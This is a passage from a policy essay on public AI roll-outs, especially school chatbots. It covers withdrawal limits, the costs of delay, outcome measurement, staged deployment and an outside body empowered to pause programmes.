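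On the other hand, AI is much easier to withdraw. OpenAI did not have to send anyone to collect the faulty copies, whereas the American regulator's rule on bed rails left older rails on people's beds. This is a strong argument for a more relaxed approach to early AI deployment than to early robot deployment, but it has limits:

- If a school runs a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, the developer cannot withdraw it. China's AI plan encourages open-source models, which makes this more likely.
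- An organisation may already have changed around the AI. A school that has dismissed its tutors has the same problem as a care home that has let its night staff go.
- Withdrawing the model does not undo the harm. Pupils who spent a year copying answers still have to learn the material.

When one model serves a whole country, a single fault can also affect every user at once. The Japanese government tries to limit this risk in its own offices by keeping a choice of models and providers. A ministry could ask for the same choice in a school contract.

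### The cost of going slowly

Delay also does harm. The Japanese government cites a projection that faster AI adoption will raise annual productivity growth by 0.2 percentage points. If a one-year delay meant that Japan missed a year of that extra growth, output would be about 0.2% lower than it could have been. In an economy of roughly ¥600 trillion, that is ¥1.2 trillion a year, or about ¥10,000 (some 60 US dollars) per resident, until the country caught up. The Commission makes a similar argument about Europe, where output per hour is almost 20% below the American level. It attributes the gap mainly to weaknesses in making and adopting digital technology.

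Delaying useful AI can do harm in medicine and cybersecurity. The Commission wants AI to help detect cancer and heart disease earlier, including in areas with few specialists. If a tool finds tumours that local doctors miss, patients may die while officials debate whether to use it. Japan's second plan encourages organisations to use highly capable frontier AI to find and repair weaknesses in their systems, because AI agents may soon be able to find and attack the same weaknesses.

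Poor schools may have the most to gain from AI. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025), a World Bank study, tested a six-week after-school programme in which Nigerian secondary-school pupils used a chatbot with a teacher's guidance, mostly to learn English. Pupils offered the programme scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on tests than those who were not, a large effect for such a short programme. Some of the gain may have come from the extra lessons rather than the AI, because the comparison group had none. Still, a child in a Salvadoran village with no tutor could lose a great deal if the government spent years studying a good AI tutor before providing it.

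Waiting does not keep pupils away from AI, either. About 40% of Europeans aged 16 to 24 use generative AI for learning, according to data.europa.eu, the EU's data portal. A chatbot that a teacher has chosen, with limits on what it does, could be safer than the one pupils already use at home.

These are strong arguments for using AI where it helps, and they should prevail for most business uses. They are weaker arguments for giving every pupil the same product by a fixed date. The benefits in Nigeria came with teachers involved, and the harm in Turkey came from an ordinary, unrestricted chatbot. A roll-out too fast for teachers to be trained could give a million pupils the worse version.

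Safety gates for vulnerable users would also cost only a small part of the ¥1.2 trillion, because factories could still adopt maintenance software while a ministry tests a school chatbot or a care home tests an AI companion.

### Measure results next to adoption

A government that publishes an adoption rate could also publish figures for at least one result and one harm. For a school chatbot, the result could be pupils' scores on a test taken without AI, and the harm could be the number of serious incidents involving pupils, including those recorded by doctors and child-protection services. The Turkish experiment shows why pupils have to take the test without the chatbot.

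Three governments could do this soon. The European Commission is setting up an AI Observatory to develop indicators and may change its 2030 targets. Japan has yet to choose its benchmarks, and China could define its 90% target in a way that records which uses helped people.

A programme's results take longer to measure than its number of users, and many factors besides the programme affect them. Japanese officials made this point when they defended counting product launches. A ministry can therefore keep adoption rates for day-to-day management, such as finding schools without a working connection, but it should not use them to decide whether the programme has succeeded.

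### Pay for evidence

The higher add-on in Japan's care insurance offers a model because it depends on results and does not penalise a home for respecting a resident's refusal. In a school contract, the ministry could hold back part of the fee until an independent evaluator has compared schools with and without the chatbot. The ministry should not pay per active pupil, because the company would then earn more from a child who can't stop talking to the chatbot. Pupils who prefer to work without the chatbot should have another way to do the lesson, and their school should not be penalised.

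Conditions like these slow adoption, which is probably one reason so few Japanese homes claim the higher add-on. Slower adoption is acceptable when the users are children or people with dementia, but demanding such evidence from every small company that buys accounting software would be wasteful.

### Limit the size of each step

Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one pupil in 5,000. Giving it to a million pupils would harm about 200. A first stage with 1,000 pupils would have an 18% chance of including at least one such case, but a second stage with 10,000 would have an 86% chance. A third stage could cover 100,000 pupils. If each stage lasted four months, El Salvador could complete all three in a year and still have a year left before its deadline. The government could also draw lots to decide which schools start first.

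Two rules would adapt this to AI. After a major model change, a small group of schools should get the new version before the rest. The limits should also depend on what the system is allowed to do, so that a tutor that only discusses fractions can spread faster than a companion that remembers a child's secrets. Utah did something similar when it allowed a short list of treatments for a small number of patients.

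Staged deployment works only if somebody looks for harm. Flattery, dependence and weaker learning rarely lead to incident reports, so evaluators would need to read a sample of conversations, with names removed and with the agreement of pupils and parents, and survey pupils who have stopped using the chatbot.

### Give somebody outside the programme the power to stop it

The ministry that announced the target and the company that supplies the product both have reasons to continue, so a government could give an outside body the power to pause a publicly funded roll-out to vulnerable users. This power would be much narrower than a licence for all AI, and the government could write it into its own contracts without a new law.

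Such a body needs enough skilled staff to question a developer's claims. When Japan decided to double the staff of its AI Safety Institute, it compared itself with the British institute, which had about 200 people and an initial budget of about £100 million. In the second plan, the government wants to connect the institute's evaluations to the ministries' guidelines and work. That would make the institute an influential adviser, but it would also need the power to refuse approval to serve as a safety gate.

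Ethics boards in Europe have used such powers, sometimes causing long delays. A time limit would shorten these delays. For example, a pause could end after 60 days unless the body published its reasons for extending it. About four in five Europeans think AI should be carefully regulated for safety even if that slows developers down, so voters may tolerate some delay.

The body also has to hear about problems in time. Unlike the rules of China's robot pilot, a school contract could count a prompt report as fulfilling a duty, keep payments going during a short pause, and penalize the company only for hiding an incident.

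Finally, schools need a way to manage while the chatbot is off. They could keep their textbooks and tutors, and teach without the chatbot for one week each term. That week would also let teachers regularly check what their pupils can do on their own.
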